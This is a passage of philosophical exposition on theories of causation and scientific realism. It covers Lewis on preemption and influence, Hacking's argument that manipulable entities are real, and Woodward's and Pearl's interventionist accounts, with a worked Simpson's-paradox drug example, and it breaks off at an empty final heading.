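In 1986 Lewis had compared this case with one in which Suzy throws in the same way but Billy is absent, so the shattering does depend on her throw. Since the process from her hand to the bottle is the same in both cases, he counted her throw as a cause in both. He later gave this up for several reasons, including trumping, a kind of case that Jonathan Schaffer had discovered.

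In one such case, a Major and a Sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. When orders conflict, the soldiers obey the higher rank, so Lewis thought that they advanced because of the Major's order and not the Sergeant's. But they would still have advanced if either man had kept silent, so their advance depends on neither order. The 1986 comparison also gives the wrong result, because it counts the Sergeant's order as a cause. If only the Sergeant had shouted, the advance would have depended on his order, and the process from his shout to the soldiers' movement might have been just the same.

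The Major's order might block the Sergeant's somewhere in the soldiers' brains, in which case a chain could still distinguish the two orders. Lewis granted this possibility but saw no reason why it had to be so. To rule it out, he used Schaffer's example of a world where the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell in the morning to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell in the evening. By stipulation, nothing happens between a spell and its effect, so no intermediate events can form a chain. Trumping is weaker evidence against the 1973 theory than late preemption. Bernstein notes that some philosophers classify trumping as overdetermination, which would make both orders causes, whereas in late preemption it is very hard to deny that Suzy's throw alone broke the bottle.

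### Influence

Billy's rock would have shattered the glass slightly later and sent the pieces flying in other directions. If that would have been a different event, the actual shattering depended on Suzy after all. Lewis objected that we don't normally think events are so fragile. He had once postponed a seminar from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place. In his view, we have never settled how much an event can change before it becomes a different event.

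He therefore looked for a definition that does not depend on the answer. An alteration of an event is one exact way in which it, or something similar in its place, might have happened, including the way it actually did. Take two distinct events $C$ and $E$ that both occurred. $C$ influences $E$ if there is a substantial range of different alterations of $C$, none too distant from what actually happened, and a range of alterations of $E$, at least some of which differ, such that

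$$O(C_1) \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O(E_1), \quad O(C_2) \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O(E_2), \quad \ldots$$

The 1973 test depended only on whether $E$ would have occurred without $C$. The new one also depends on when and how $E$ would have occurred if $C$ had occurred at another time or in another way. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. If the Major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover, but if the Sergeant had shouted it, they would have ignored him.

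Lewis compared this to finding out how a complicated machine is connected by wiggling one bit at a time and seeing what else wiggles. But he added that "You can't wiggle an event", because it has already happened where and when it did. We would need an oracle to tell us which counterfactuals were true. Someone who can overwrite an activation in a neural network and rerun the network on the same input has something close to this oracle. Removing a component tries only one alteration, so it can miss influence that setting the component to many different values would reveal.

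Lewis's later theory still defines causation by chains, which are now chains of influence. Lewis gave the example of a neuroscientist who wants Jones to act in a certain way and reads his brain to see whether he will. If not, she will take control of him, but he does what she wants without her help. No change to his initial brain state would have changed what he did, so that state does not directly influence his action. But it influences his brain state just after the reading, when it is too late for her to step in, and the later state influences his action. The initial state therefore counts as a cause of the action only if causation is transitive, which some philosophers dispute.

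Influence also comes in degrees, which depend on how many alterations of the cause make a difference, how far they are from what happened, and how much the resulting effects differ. Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, so strictly speaking his throw affects the shattering. Lewis thought we could ignore this, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it.

### Objections to influence

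Critics have argued that far too many things count as causes under Lewis's theory of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from Jonathan Bennett in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, but Bennett thought it caused only the delay, not the fire. Lewis accepted that whatever delays an event is one of its causes. When doctors treated the wounds of the outlaw Ned Kelly so that he would live long enough to hang, Lewis counted the doctors among the causes of the death Kelly actually died. He thought people resist this because they assume nothing can both prevent an event and cause it, whereas a delay prevents one version of the event and causes another.

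This is fairly convincing for the doctors but less so for a man who eats dinner and then takes poison. If the full stomach makes his death slower and more painful, the dinner influences the death. Few people would call it a cause of his death, though they might say it caused the death to be slow. Appealing to degrees of influence doesn't obviously help, since the dinner could make a large difference to how he dies.

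It is also unclear which alterations are "too distant". If Billy had thrown early enough, his rock would have hit the bottle first, so some alterations of his throw do change the shattering. Lewis set these aside as too distant when we are comparing the two throws. He hoped that the vagueness of his definition matched the vagueness of our idea of causation. Jovanović (2025) suggests in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation* that we can always find a change slight enough that it would affect the shattering if made to Suzy's throw but not if made to Billy's. That may be true, but if we choose the size of the change to get this result, we must already know whose throw was the cause.

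In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Schaffer (2001) argues that a cause can have almost no influence and that something can have great influence without being a cause. In his example, Pam electrocutes Vic by pressing the only button in her room, while Bob watches from another room and leaves his huge switchboard untouched. Pam is plainly the one who caused the shock. Yet Vic would have received the same shock however she had pressed the button, whereas Bob could have changed it in countless ways by touching his controls. Schaffer adds that Pam's button would not have worked any earlier and that Bob would have stepped in if she had been a millisecond late, so her pressing it when she did makes at most a millisecond's difference.

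*In defence of influence?* (Noordhof 2001) answers on Lewis's behalf that operating a switchboard is not a way of watching, so it should not count as an alteration of Bob's watching. Pam's influence is also larger than it looks, because Lewis counted throwing a heavier rock as an alteration of Suzy's throw, and so could count pressing a button that delivers a stronger current as an alteration of what Pam did.

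But Noordhof then repairs the example. Suppose Bob is a backup who acts on what he sees, and none of his controls could have affected Pam's signal at the moment she sent it. His watching at that moment did nothing to Vic, but if he had been watching at a slightly different time, when his controls worked, he might have changed the shock. To get the right answer, Lewis would have to count a different button for Pam as a close alteration and a slightly different time for Bob as a distant one. Noordhof doubts that any natural measure of distance gives both results, and this seems a more serious problem than Schaffer's original case. Jovanović agrees that Lewis can answer Schaffer, but thinks that an example of Ned Hall's succeeds because it is a case of late preemption, where Lewis has no chain of influence to appeal to.

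Goh (2020) questions the degrees of influence, using an example from Michael Strevens. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical balls at a jar, Bruno directly and Sylvie on a path that would ricochet twice. The balls collide and exactly swap paths, and Sylvie's ball shatters the jar. If she had fired at a slightly different time or angle, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have shattered the jar in the same way. Her shot therefore seems to have no influence on the shattering. Sungho Choi replied that there is a chain of influence, because a change in her ball's mass just before the collision would have changed how the jar broke. Goh accepts this for the sake of argument but points out that a chain carries only as much influence as its weaker link. Bruno's shot would then be much more of a cause than Sylvie's, although hers seems to be at least as much of one.

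Schaffer thinks that Lewis left out the physical process that connects a cause to its effect. A current ran from Pam's button to Vic, and none ran from Bob's switchboard. But causation cannot consist only of physical connection. In another example of Hall's that Lewis discusses, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that would otherwise have shot down a bomber, and the bomber goes on to destroy its target. The pilot helped to cause the destruction, although no process need run from his guns to the target. Schaffer allows for such cases by suggesting that one event causes another when a process leading to the effect depends on the cause. His proposal therefore still relies on dependence, but it considers what the process depends on as well as what the effect depends on.

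## Hacking's argument: what can be used as a tool is real

Lewis's examples mostly involve things nobody doubts exist, like rocks and shouted orders. Physicists also explain events by things nobody can see, such as electrons, and philosophers have long argued about whether these are real or only useful fictions. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking complained that both sides looked almost entirely at theories and neglected experiments.

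Hacking traced his belief in electrons to a conversation about an experiment at Stanford University. A friend was looking for free quarks, hypothetical loose particles with a third of an electron's charge. The physicists took a ball of the metal niobium weighing less than a ten-thousandth of a gram and cooled it until it became superconducting. They measured its charge from how it moved in a field, much as Robert Millikan had done with oil drops, and then changed the charge little by little. They could bring the charge to exactly zero unless the ball carried a quark, in which case the closest they could get was a third of an electron's charge above or below zero.

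Hacking asked how the physicists changed the ball's charge. His friend said they sprayed the ball with electrons to lower the charge, or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts, to raise it. "So far as I'm concerned, if you can spray them then they are real," Hacking wrote. He came to believe in electrons and positrons because the physicists routinely used them to do something else. He drew no conclusion about quarks, which the experiment was meant to find.

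### Believing in electrons but not in a theory of them

Philosophers call Hacking's position entity realism. The usual case for believing in unobservable things starts from theories. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Larry Laudan replied with a long list of theories that had been successful but turned out to be false. Bas van Fraassen held that accepting a theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things. Hacking doubted that debating theories could settle the matter, because it only tests one representation of the world against another.

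Hacking thought we could believe in electrons and still doubt every theory of them. J. J. Thomson, Lorentz, Bohr and Millikan held different theories of the electron, and later physicists used incompatible models for different purposes, some treating it as a particle and others as a cloud. He thought they were all talking about the same thing. He relied on Putnam's view that a word like "electron" can refer to whatever causes certain effects, even if its users describe that cause wrongly.

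Sankey (2012), in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, points out a difficulty in explaining how a word can fail to refer. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. If "phlogiston" had meant whatever is responsible for burning, it would have referred to something. To explain why it didn't, we have to make some description part of the word's meaning, and this brings back a little of the theory that Hacking wanted to do without.

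### The electron gun

Hacking's main example in *Experimentation and scientific realism* was PEGGY II, an electron gun that physicists built at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in the late 1970s to test for parity violation. A process respects parity if its mirror image happens just as readily. Physicists already knew that the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, violates parity when particles exchange charge. They did not know whether it also does so in weak neutral currents, where particles interact without exchanging charge.

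Physicists call an electron right-handed if its spin points along its direction of travel and left-handed if it points against it. A mirror turns one kind into the other. The physicists therefore planned to fire both kinds at deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and compare how often they scattered. They expected a difference of only about one part in ten thousand, so they needed a very large number of electrons with mostly aligned spins.

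The gun produced these from a crystal of gallium arsenide. When circularly polarised laser light of the right colour strikes the crystal, it emits more electrons spinning one way than the other. A thin coating of caesium and oxygen helps them escape from the surface. Reversing the polarisation of the light reverses the spins, and the physicists did this at random so that they would not mistake a slow drift in their equipment for the effect. They then accelerated the electrons towards the target. The left-handed ones scattered slightly more often, which showed that weak neutral currents violate parity.

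Nobody on the team was testing whether electrons exist. They took this for granted when they designed the gun, along with facts about how electrons respond to light and to electric fields. Hacking's argument is roughly this:

1. Experimenters know some of the causal powers of electrons.
2. They rely on these powers to design new kinds of device, which regularly succeed in affecting other, less well understood parts of nature.
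3. People who know this have good reason to believe that electrons are real, even if no current theory of electrons is true.

The argument needs more than one lucky effect, and Hacking acknowledged that many prototypes fail before one works. It also doesn't cover everything that appears in an experiment. The bosons that physicists believed to carry the weak neutral current were still hypothetical by Hacking's standard, because the team was studying them rather than using them. He added that PEGGY II would keep working even if the best theory of electrons needed radical revision.

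Hacking denied that he was inferring the existence of electrons from the gun's success. He thought this would get the order of events wrong, because the physicists already relied on electrons when they designed the gun. He also considered whether good experimenters might just be inclined to treat whatever they think about as real, and replied that they remain doubtful about many other theoretical entities. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, finds this reply unsatisfactory, because experimenters might instead be inclined to believe in whatever they think they are using as a tool.

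The physicist and historian Allan Franklin agrees that manipulating something can give us grounds for believing in it, but objects that PEGGY II "comes far too late", since physicists had believed in electrons long before it was built. This is a good objection to a claim that such devices first convinced physicists, but a weaker one to Hacking's main claim, that they now provide the best evidence.

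### Home truths

Nobody can use electrons without knowing something about them. Alan Musgrave made fun of entity realism by imagining a man who believes in hobgoblins but has no beliefs about what they do or are like. Musgrave concluded that such a man believes nothing. Sankey answers that Hacking does not hold this view, since he wrote that we know an enormous amount about how electrons behave.

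Hacking called the knowledge that experimenters rely on "home truths", meaning modest generalisations about what an entity does. Miller gives an electron's mass, charge and spin as examples. Margaret Morrison doubted that home truths could be separated from theory, because they usually come as parts of larger theories or models. Spin supports her point, since it is hard to explain without quantum theory.

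Sidzińska replies that a home truth is whatever an experiment takes for granted without testing it. This describes how experimenters work, but it allows the same claim to be a home truth in one laboratory and a conjecture in another, and it doesn't show that home truths are independent of theory. Hacking's argument doesn't need them to be, and requires only that some claims, such as that electrons have a negative charge, can survive when physicists replace the theories around them. He thought that sometimes theory leads and sometimes experiment does, and pointed out that engineers had working steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Similarly, physicists found the polarising effect of gallium arsenide by chance during an unrelated experiment.

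### Why biologists trust microscopes

In *Microscopes*, another chapter of the same book, Hacking gave a related account of seeing very small things. He asked how biologists know that the shapes they see are in the specimen and are not artefacts, meaning products of the instrument or of the way the specimen was prepared. This was a serious problem in 1800. Xavier Bichat, the founder of the study of living tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, and in the 1860s scientists were still debating whether certain globules, which were in fact artefacts, were real.

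Hacking thought that optical theory was a fairly small part of the answer. Until Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 that a microscope forms its image from diffracted light, its users had the wrong idea of how it worked, but they were still right about much of what they saw. Hacking also mentions physicists who used a microscope to produce images of large molecules. They first thought the images were like shadows, then decided they came from diffraction, but went on trusting the same pictures.

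Hacking thought that people learn to see through a microscope by doing things with it. They can gain confidence in what they see by interfering with the specimen. A biologist might push a fine glass needle into one part of a cell, turn a screw, and watch fluid come out of the tip. If the cell changes as expected, she has better reason to think that the microscope is working and that this part of the cell is where it appears to be.

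Users can also compare instruments. Low-powered electron microscopes reveal small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer suspected that they were artefacts. He put slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot again, and compared images from electron and fluorescence microscopes. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes. An electron microscope detects electrons that pass through the specimen, whereas a fluorescence microscope detects light that the specimen gives off, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern.

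Hacking denied that this was an inference from a theory's success to its truth. "Dense body" is hardly a theoretical term, because it means only something that shows up in an electron microscope without staining, and the argument didn't require anyone to know what the dots were. That makes it more modest than Putnam's argument, but it still seems to be an inference about what caused the dots, though Skaer may have made it too quickly to notice. The entry on physics experiments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it may take theory to tell whether two instruments are really different, though elementary physics is enough in this case. A more practical limitation is that if the slicing had damaged the platelets, both instruments might have shown the same damage.

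Hacking used the grid to argue against van Fraassen, who thought we see the moons of Jupiter through a telescope, because we could go there and look, but do not see platelets through a microscope. The manufacturer draws a large lettered grid in ink, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. A dozen kinds of microscope then show the same letters. Hacking thought nobody could seriously doubt that the tiny disc had this structure, since people had made it that way. This argument is strong but slightly circular, because he also said we know the process is reliable by checking its products under a microscope. He did not think agreement between instruments was conclusive, or the only reason to trust them. Biochemistry, for example, can show that the structures in an image have distinct chemical properties.

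### What kind of argument it is

Many critics think that Hacking's case for electrons is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a claim because it would explain the facts better than any rival. According to David Resnik, nobody can rationally claim to use something as a tool without evidence that it has the right causal powers. In Sankey's similar reconstruction of the argument, physicists think that their instruments emit electrons, and the success of their experiments would be very hard to explain if there were no electrons.

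Opponents of realism often reject such inferences about unobservable things, and Reiner and Pierson (1995) argue that this makes Hacking's argument as weak as the others. They also find a second inference in it, because even if something unobservable is producing the effects, we have to infer that it is one kind of thing and not two or a thousand.

The critics seem right that Hacking's argument relies on an inference. As he points out, the physicists believed in electrons before they built the gun, but this doesn't show what justified their belief, and the success of earlier devices was presumably part of the justification. Still, his argument may not be as weak as other inferences of this kind. The theories on Laudan's list explained and predicted well, but most of them did not let anyone build new devices that depended on the entities they posited. Miller thinks Hacking can consistently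 give little weight to scientists' explanations and still use an inference to the best explanation himself, because he wants to explain their success in manipulating things.

Miller considers this one of five ways to read the argument:

| Reading | Why we should believe in electrons | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No miracles | Experimenters' success would otherwise be a miracle | It will not persuade anyone who rejects inference to the best explanation |
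| Indispensability | Experimenters can't do their work without treating electrons as real, so they must believe in them to be consistent | A belief may be indispensable to someone's work and still be false |
| Transcendental | Experiments of this kind would be impossible if electrons did not exist | Hacking at most sketches such an argument, and each entity may need its own |
| Vichian, after the philosopher Giambattista Vico | People know the causes of what they can make | People can often produce an effect without fully understanding its causes |
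| Non-argument | Laboratory practice shows directly that electrons exist, so no argument is needed | Electrons are not as obvious as hands or stones |

The first three readings are compatible, and Miller thinks they may make a stronger case together than any one does alone. The Vichian reading fits badly with realism, because realists think truth does not depend on what humans can do. The last reading makes all the others pointless.

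Sidzińska prefers the last. She takes Hacking to be a pragmatist in the tradition of John Dewey, who rejected the "spectator theory" of knowledge, the view that knowing something means having a correct picture of it. For a pragmatist, people show what they know by acting successfully. She thinks critics who look for a hidden inference or theory are assuming the spectator theory without defending it. She adds that everyone who takes ibuprofen for a headache or uses the lithium in a phone battery already treats these substances as real.

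This is a plausible account of Hacking's attitude, and he acknowledged a debt to Dewey. But it probably won't satisfy someone who isn't already a pragmatist. People have acted confidently on beliefs in things that don't exist. If relief from a headache is a reason to believe in ibuprofen, the natural explanation of why is that something in the tablet must have caused the relief.

### Things that nobody can manipulate

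Other critics think Hacking's test is too narrow. Nobody can manipulate a distant star, but few people doubt that stars exist. Dudley Shapere raised the case of gravitational lenses, massive objects that bend the light passing near them. Astronomers cannot use them as tools, but they can observe how they affect light.

Sidzińska and Robert Nola give the standard reply that manipulation is sufficient but not necessary to show that something is real, so Hacking's test doesn't apply to gravitational lenses. This defends the test, but not everything Hacking said. In 1989 he wrote that he was very disinclined to say that we can observe such a lens, and according to Sidzińska he thought that astronomers could do no better than theories that fit the observations. To support that view, he needs the further claim that only manipulation is good enough, which Shapere's example makes hard to accept.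 Even Hacking's own account of microscopes gives some weight to agreement between instruments, which doesn't require anyone to use dense bodies for anything.

### Manipulating things that may not exist

Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, argues that successful manipulation sometimes leads us to believe in things that do not exist, so it is not sufficient to show that something is real. His first example is the transistor, which John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley discovered in 1947. Bardeen and Brattain were trying to amplify a current by pressing metal contacts against a semiconductor. When one contact was accidentally out of place, the device finally worked, but only with the opposite voltage to the one they expected. It behaved as if they had injected positively charged particles.

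There were no such particles. According to Gelfert, only electrons move freely in a solid of this kind. Where an electron is missing, the positive charge of the surrounding atoms is no longer balanced. This gap, called a hole, can travel through the material like a bubble through water. Engineers can inject and control holes, but Gelfert thinks that a hole, like any other absence, is not a thing. He cites Lewis, who held that a void is nothing at all and so cannot be a cause or an effect.

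Physicists call holes and similar phenomena quasi-particles. Another example is the magnon. In a magnet at its lowest energy, the spins of all $N$ electrons point the same way. Every spin can then tilt a little, each contributing $1/N$ of the change, so that the total effect is the same as if one spin had flipped. Physicists treat this shared disturbance as a single particle.

Hacking wrote that the decisive evidence for electron spin came when physicists could polarise electrons and so change how they scatter. Gelfert points out that physicists have similar control over quasi-particles. They have injected spin-polarised quasi-particles from one thin film into another, and have used spin-polarised currents to reverse the magnetism of small regions of metal. If such control shows that electrons are real, it should also show that quasi-particles are real.

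Hacking could accept this and say that quasi-particles exist. Gelfert thinks this would be a mistake, because no particular set of electrons makes up a given quasi-particle. The only candidate is the whole collection of about $10^{23}$ electrons in the sample, which can support excitons (another kind of quasi-particle) and magnons at once. If Hacking instead denies that quasi-particles exist, he needs a theory to explain why they behave so much like particles, but he wanted to decide what exists without relying on theories.

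Gelfert's argument depends on treating "only electrons move freely in a solid" as a home truth, but this sweeping claim about what solids contain seems at least as theoretical as the claim that there are holes. One could also call a hole real in the way a wave is real, as something a great many particles do together. But calling holes real would then not mean that they are a separate kind of thing, which is what Hacking seemed to claim about electrons.

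Hasok Chang gives similar cases from the history of science. The chemist Georg Stahl seemed to add phlogiston to substances and remove it, and Count Rumford used mirrors to direct "frigorific rays", which he believed carried cold. Sidzińska answers that these men were manipulating something real but had not yet isolated it properly. She accepts that successful manipulation shows only that something there has the power to produce the effect, and may not show what it is. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes entity realism a weaker view. Gelfert's question also arises for features that researchers can turn up or down inside a neural network.

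Sidzińska borrows another example from Nola. In the nineteenth century, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis suspected that "cadaveric particles" on doctors' hands were giving women in labour a fatal fever. He made the doctors wash their hands after examining corpses, and far fewer women died. The drop in deaths was good evidence that the doctors had been carrying something deadly, but he could not infer from it that they had been carrying bacteria.

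## Woodward and Pearl: causes as what an intervention would change

Semmelweis found a cause of the fever by controlling it, and several philosophers have held that we should understand causation through such control. In 1955 Douglas Gasking compared causes to recipes. Putting things on a fire is a general method for making them hot, and iron that gets hot enough also glows. We have no general method for making things glow, and Gasking thought this was why we say that heat makes iron glow, not that glowing makes it hot. G. H. von Wright in 1971, and Peter Menzies and Huw Price in 1993, tied causation more explicitly to human action. For Menzies and Price, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second.

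Critics called these agency theories circular, because manipulating something already means causing it to change. Von Wright replied that an action does not cause its result. If a window stays shut, nobody has opened it, so the window's coming open is part of the action and not an effect of it. Menzies and Price replied that everyone knows from experience what it is to achieve one thing by doing another, and that this experience requires no concept of a cause.

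Critics also asked about causes that nobody can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory* quotes von Wright's answer for the eruption of Vesuvius that destroyed Pompeii. He broke the eruption down into smaller events of kinds people can produce, such as a stone hitting someone's head or a roof giving way under a load. Menzies and Price gave a similar answer for the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, saying that it resembles the models of moving plates that seismologists build. But a small model can look like an earthquake and leave out processes that matter only at full size. To count as relevantly similar, the model must work by the same causal processes as the earthquake, so the theory has to rely on causation after all.

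Pearl and Woodward left the human agent out of their accounts of causation, and in doing so gave up on defining causation in non-causal terms. Price later argued that Woodward's view is closer to the agency theory than Woodward believes, and that the agency theory has some advantages Woodward misses.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Pearl represents causal claims as equations. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, starts with a disease $x$ and a symptom $y$:

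$$y = \beta x + u_Y,$$

where $u_Y$ stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra allows us to rewrite this as $x = (y - u_Y)/\beta$, which looks as if the symptom produced the disease. A structural equation therefore has a direction. The variables on the right determine the one on the left, and a diagram shows this with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Pearl also assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism, so that one can change while the others stay the same. An intervention that sets $X$ to the value $x$, written $do(X=x)$, deletes the equation for $X$, puts $X = x$ in its place, and leaves every other equation alone.

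Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, work through an example with 700 patients who chose whether to take a drug. The model has three variables: the patient's sex ($Z$), whether the patient took the drug ($X$), and whether the patient recovered ($Y$). Sex affects both the choice and the recovery:

$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \qquad x = f_X(z, u_X), \qquad y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y).$$

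| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 87 patients, 93% recovered | 270 patients, 87% recovered |
| Women | 263 patients, 73% recovered | 80 patients, 69% recovered |
| Everyone | 350 patients, 78% recovered | 350 patients, 83% recovered |

Men and women each recovered more often with the drug, but the patients as a whole recovered less often with it. This can happen because women recovered less often than men and were much more likely to take the drug. Women made up about three quarters of those who took it and less than a quarter of those who did not.

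Someone who only observes the patients would compare the figures in the bottom row. This is called conditioning on $X$, and it gives

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = 0.93 \cdot \tfrac{87}{350} + 0.73 \cdot \tfrac{263}{350} \approx 0.78,$$

against about 0.83 for those who did not take the drug. To find out what would happen if everyone took it, we delete the equation that lets sex influence the choice. The people taking the drug would then be all 357 men and all 343 women:

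$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = 0.93 \cdot \tfrac{357}{700} + 0.73 \cdot \tfrac{343}{700} \approx 0.832.$$

If nobody took it, the same calculation gives 0.782. Patients who took the drug recovered about five percentage points less often, yet giving it to everyone would raise recovery by five points. In general, when $Z$ contains everything in the model that directly affects $X$,

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z),$$

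whereas conditioning uses $P(z \mid x)$ in place of $P(z)$.

We cannot tell from the table alone that this calculation is the right one. Suppose that $Z$ were the patient's blood pressure after treatment, so that the drug affected $Z$ and nothing in the model affected who took the drug. The intervention would then have no influence on $X$ to remove, so setting $X$ would give the same answer as observing it. With the same numbers, the drug would lower recovery from 83% to 78%. The right answer depends on which way the arrow between $X$ and $Z$ points, and we have to learn that from something other than the table. The calculation also assumes that making people take the drug has no effects beyond those of the drug itself, which might be false for someone with a religious objection to it.

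### Woodward's four conditions

Pearl's operator tells us how to change a model. An experimenter also needs to know whether what she has done to the world counts as the same change. Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on these theories, gives four conditions that an intervention on $X$ must meet if it is to show whether $X$ causes $Y$. In plain words:

1. The intervention alone determines $X$. An economist who gives randomly chosen people extra money does not meet this condition, because their incomes still depend partly on their jobs.
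2. The intervention doesn't affect $Y$ except through $X$. A doctor breaks this condition if patients recover because she gave them a pill, when the drug inside it does nothing.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects $Y$ by another route. Someone who sets a barometer to match the air pressure breaks this condition, because the pressure also brings the storm.
4. The other causes of $Y$ do not change along with the intervention, apart from any that lie on the path from the intervention through $X$ to $Y$. A small trial can break this condition by bad luck, if the coin tosses happen to put most of the younger patients in the treated group.

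The fourth condition follows the wording in Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), which rules out even a coincidental correlation with other causes. The first condition seems stricter than necessary, since Eberhardt and Scheines showed that researchers can also learn from "soft" interventions like the extra income, which add to a variable's usual causes without replacing them. But *Direct Cause* points out that an experimenter can carry out the stricter kind without knowing what normally influences the variable.

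The conditions don't require an intervention to be a human action. A landslide or a mutation can meet them, and scientists call such events natural experiments. So Vesuvius poses no special difficulty for Woodward. The tides are a harder case, because anything massive enough to move the moon might also pull on the sea directly, which would break the second condition. Woodward still thinks the moon causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the moon's pull alone were different.

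Woodward is less willing to say that being a raven causes a bird to be black. We can calculate what a change in the moon's pull would do, but we have no clear idea what changing a raven into a kitten would involve. Some statisticians, including Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, have raised similar doubts about treating race or sex as a cause. Woodward sympathises with them and would rather talk about the genes that control a raven's pigment. This restriction will seem odd to anyone who thinks it obvious that ravens are black because they are ravens.

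The conditions use causal terms, so the charge of circularity still applies. Woodward thinks the critics understated it, since an intervention has to meet several causal conditions besides changing $X$. But he denies that this makes his account useless. To test whether a drug cures people, a doctor needs to know how the patients came to take it and what else affects their recovery, but she doesn't already need to know whether the drug works. This is a good answer to the question of how to test a causal claim, since we do use some causal knowledge to gain more, but it doesn't explain what common feature makes causal claims true.

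On Woodward's account, if a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, her failure counts as a cause, because an intervention that made her water it would have saved it. Her failure is not a cause under a theory that requires a physical process to run from cause to effect, and neither is the fighter pilot's protection of the bomber. Nancy Cartwright objects that Woodward gives a single criterion priority over all others, such as contact or the transfer of energy. He agrees that he does, but says she has not produced a clear case where his criterion gives the wrong answer.

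### Direct causes, contributing causes and invariance

A cause can affect something by two routes that cancel out. Suppose that $Z = 2X$ and $Y = 3Z - 6X$. Raising $X$ by one raises $Z$ by two, which adds six to $Y$, but it also directly subtracts six from $Y$. No intervention on $X$ alone will change $Y$, so $X$ is not a total cause of $Y$. $X$ is still a direct cause of $Y$, because if we hold $Z$ fixed with a separate intervention and then raise $X$ by one, $Y$ falls by six. In general, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while other interventions held every other variable in the model fixed.

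Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on the model. If we learn that $X$ lowers $Y$ through another variable, $W$, and add $W$ to the model, $X$ becomes a contributing cause of $Y$ instead of a direct one. This means that a chain of direct causes leads from $X$ to $Y$, and that changing $X$ changes $Y$ when we hold every variable outside that chain fixed. For example, if we hold $W$ fixed, raising $X$ by one raises $Y$ by six through $Z$. Researchers use the same idea to separate direct from indirect effects in neural networks.

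An equation can fit all the data without describing any causes. To describe causes, according to Woodward, it must also be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold when interventions change the variables on its right-hand side. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, and it stays true when the weather changes. But the generalisation fails under the relevant intervention, putting a coin in my pocket, because a penny put there does not become a dime.

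Invariance comes in degrees. Suppose that a plant's height depends on how much water and fertiliser it gets:

$$\text{height} = a_1 \cdot \text{water} + a_2 \cdot \text{fertiliser} + U.$$

This might hold for modest changes in either, but not if someone floods the plant or heats it to 1,000°C. Nobody would call it a law of nature, but Woodward thinks it can still explain a plant's height within the range where it holds, even if we can't say exactly where that range ends. He points out that Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges, also fails at very small distances. In his view, the law and the equation for the plant differ only in degree, and a relationship that holds under more interventions gives a deeper explanation.

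Woodward adds a condition for equations with several terms. If water and fertiliser act by separate mechanisms, it should be possible to interfere with the first and change its coefficient $a_1$ without changing $a_2$. He does not claim that real plants behave this neatly. The condition helps to choose between models that fit the same data. Suppose that $Y = aX + U$ and $Z = bX + cY + V$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Z = dX + W$, where $d = b + ac$ and $W = cU + V$. The equation for $Y$ and this new one predict the same correlations as the original pair, but only the original pair implies that changing $Y$ would change $Z$. If the original pair is right, nobody could change $a$ without also changing $d$, which shows that the new pair does not describe two separate mechanisms.

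### What if things had been different?

Woodward's account of explanation follows from this. Physicists can work out the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire by treating the wire as many short pieces and adding up their contributions with Coulomb's law. The result is

$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r},$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length, $r$ is the distance from the wire, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Hempel would say that this explains the field because the result follows from a law. Woodward thinks it explains the field because it also tells us what the field would have been with twice the charge or at half the distance. The same method gives the field if someone bends the wire into a circle or winds it into a coil. It also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

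Hempel's standard does not rule out irrelevant facts. If a man regularly takes birth-control pills, and nobody who does so becomes pregnant, it follows that he will not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. In Woodward's terms, we cannot use the argument to correctly answer a "what if things had been different" question. He thinks that answering a range of such questions is both necessary and sufficient for explanation.

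This requires more of an explanation than Lewis did. Lewis thought the doctor who spoke of opium's "dormitive virtue" had explained a little, whereas Woodward would want to know how the patient's sleep depends on the dose, or on the drug's chemistry. Woodward's 1997 paper is about general facts, however, and sets aside preemption and overdetermination, which arise when we explain particular events. Lewis designed his account for particular events, so he and Woodward are not always answering the same question.

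### Comparison with Lewis and Hacking

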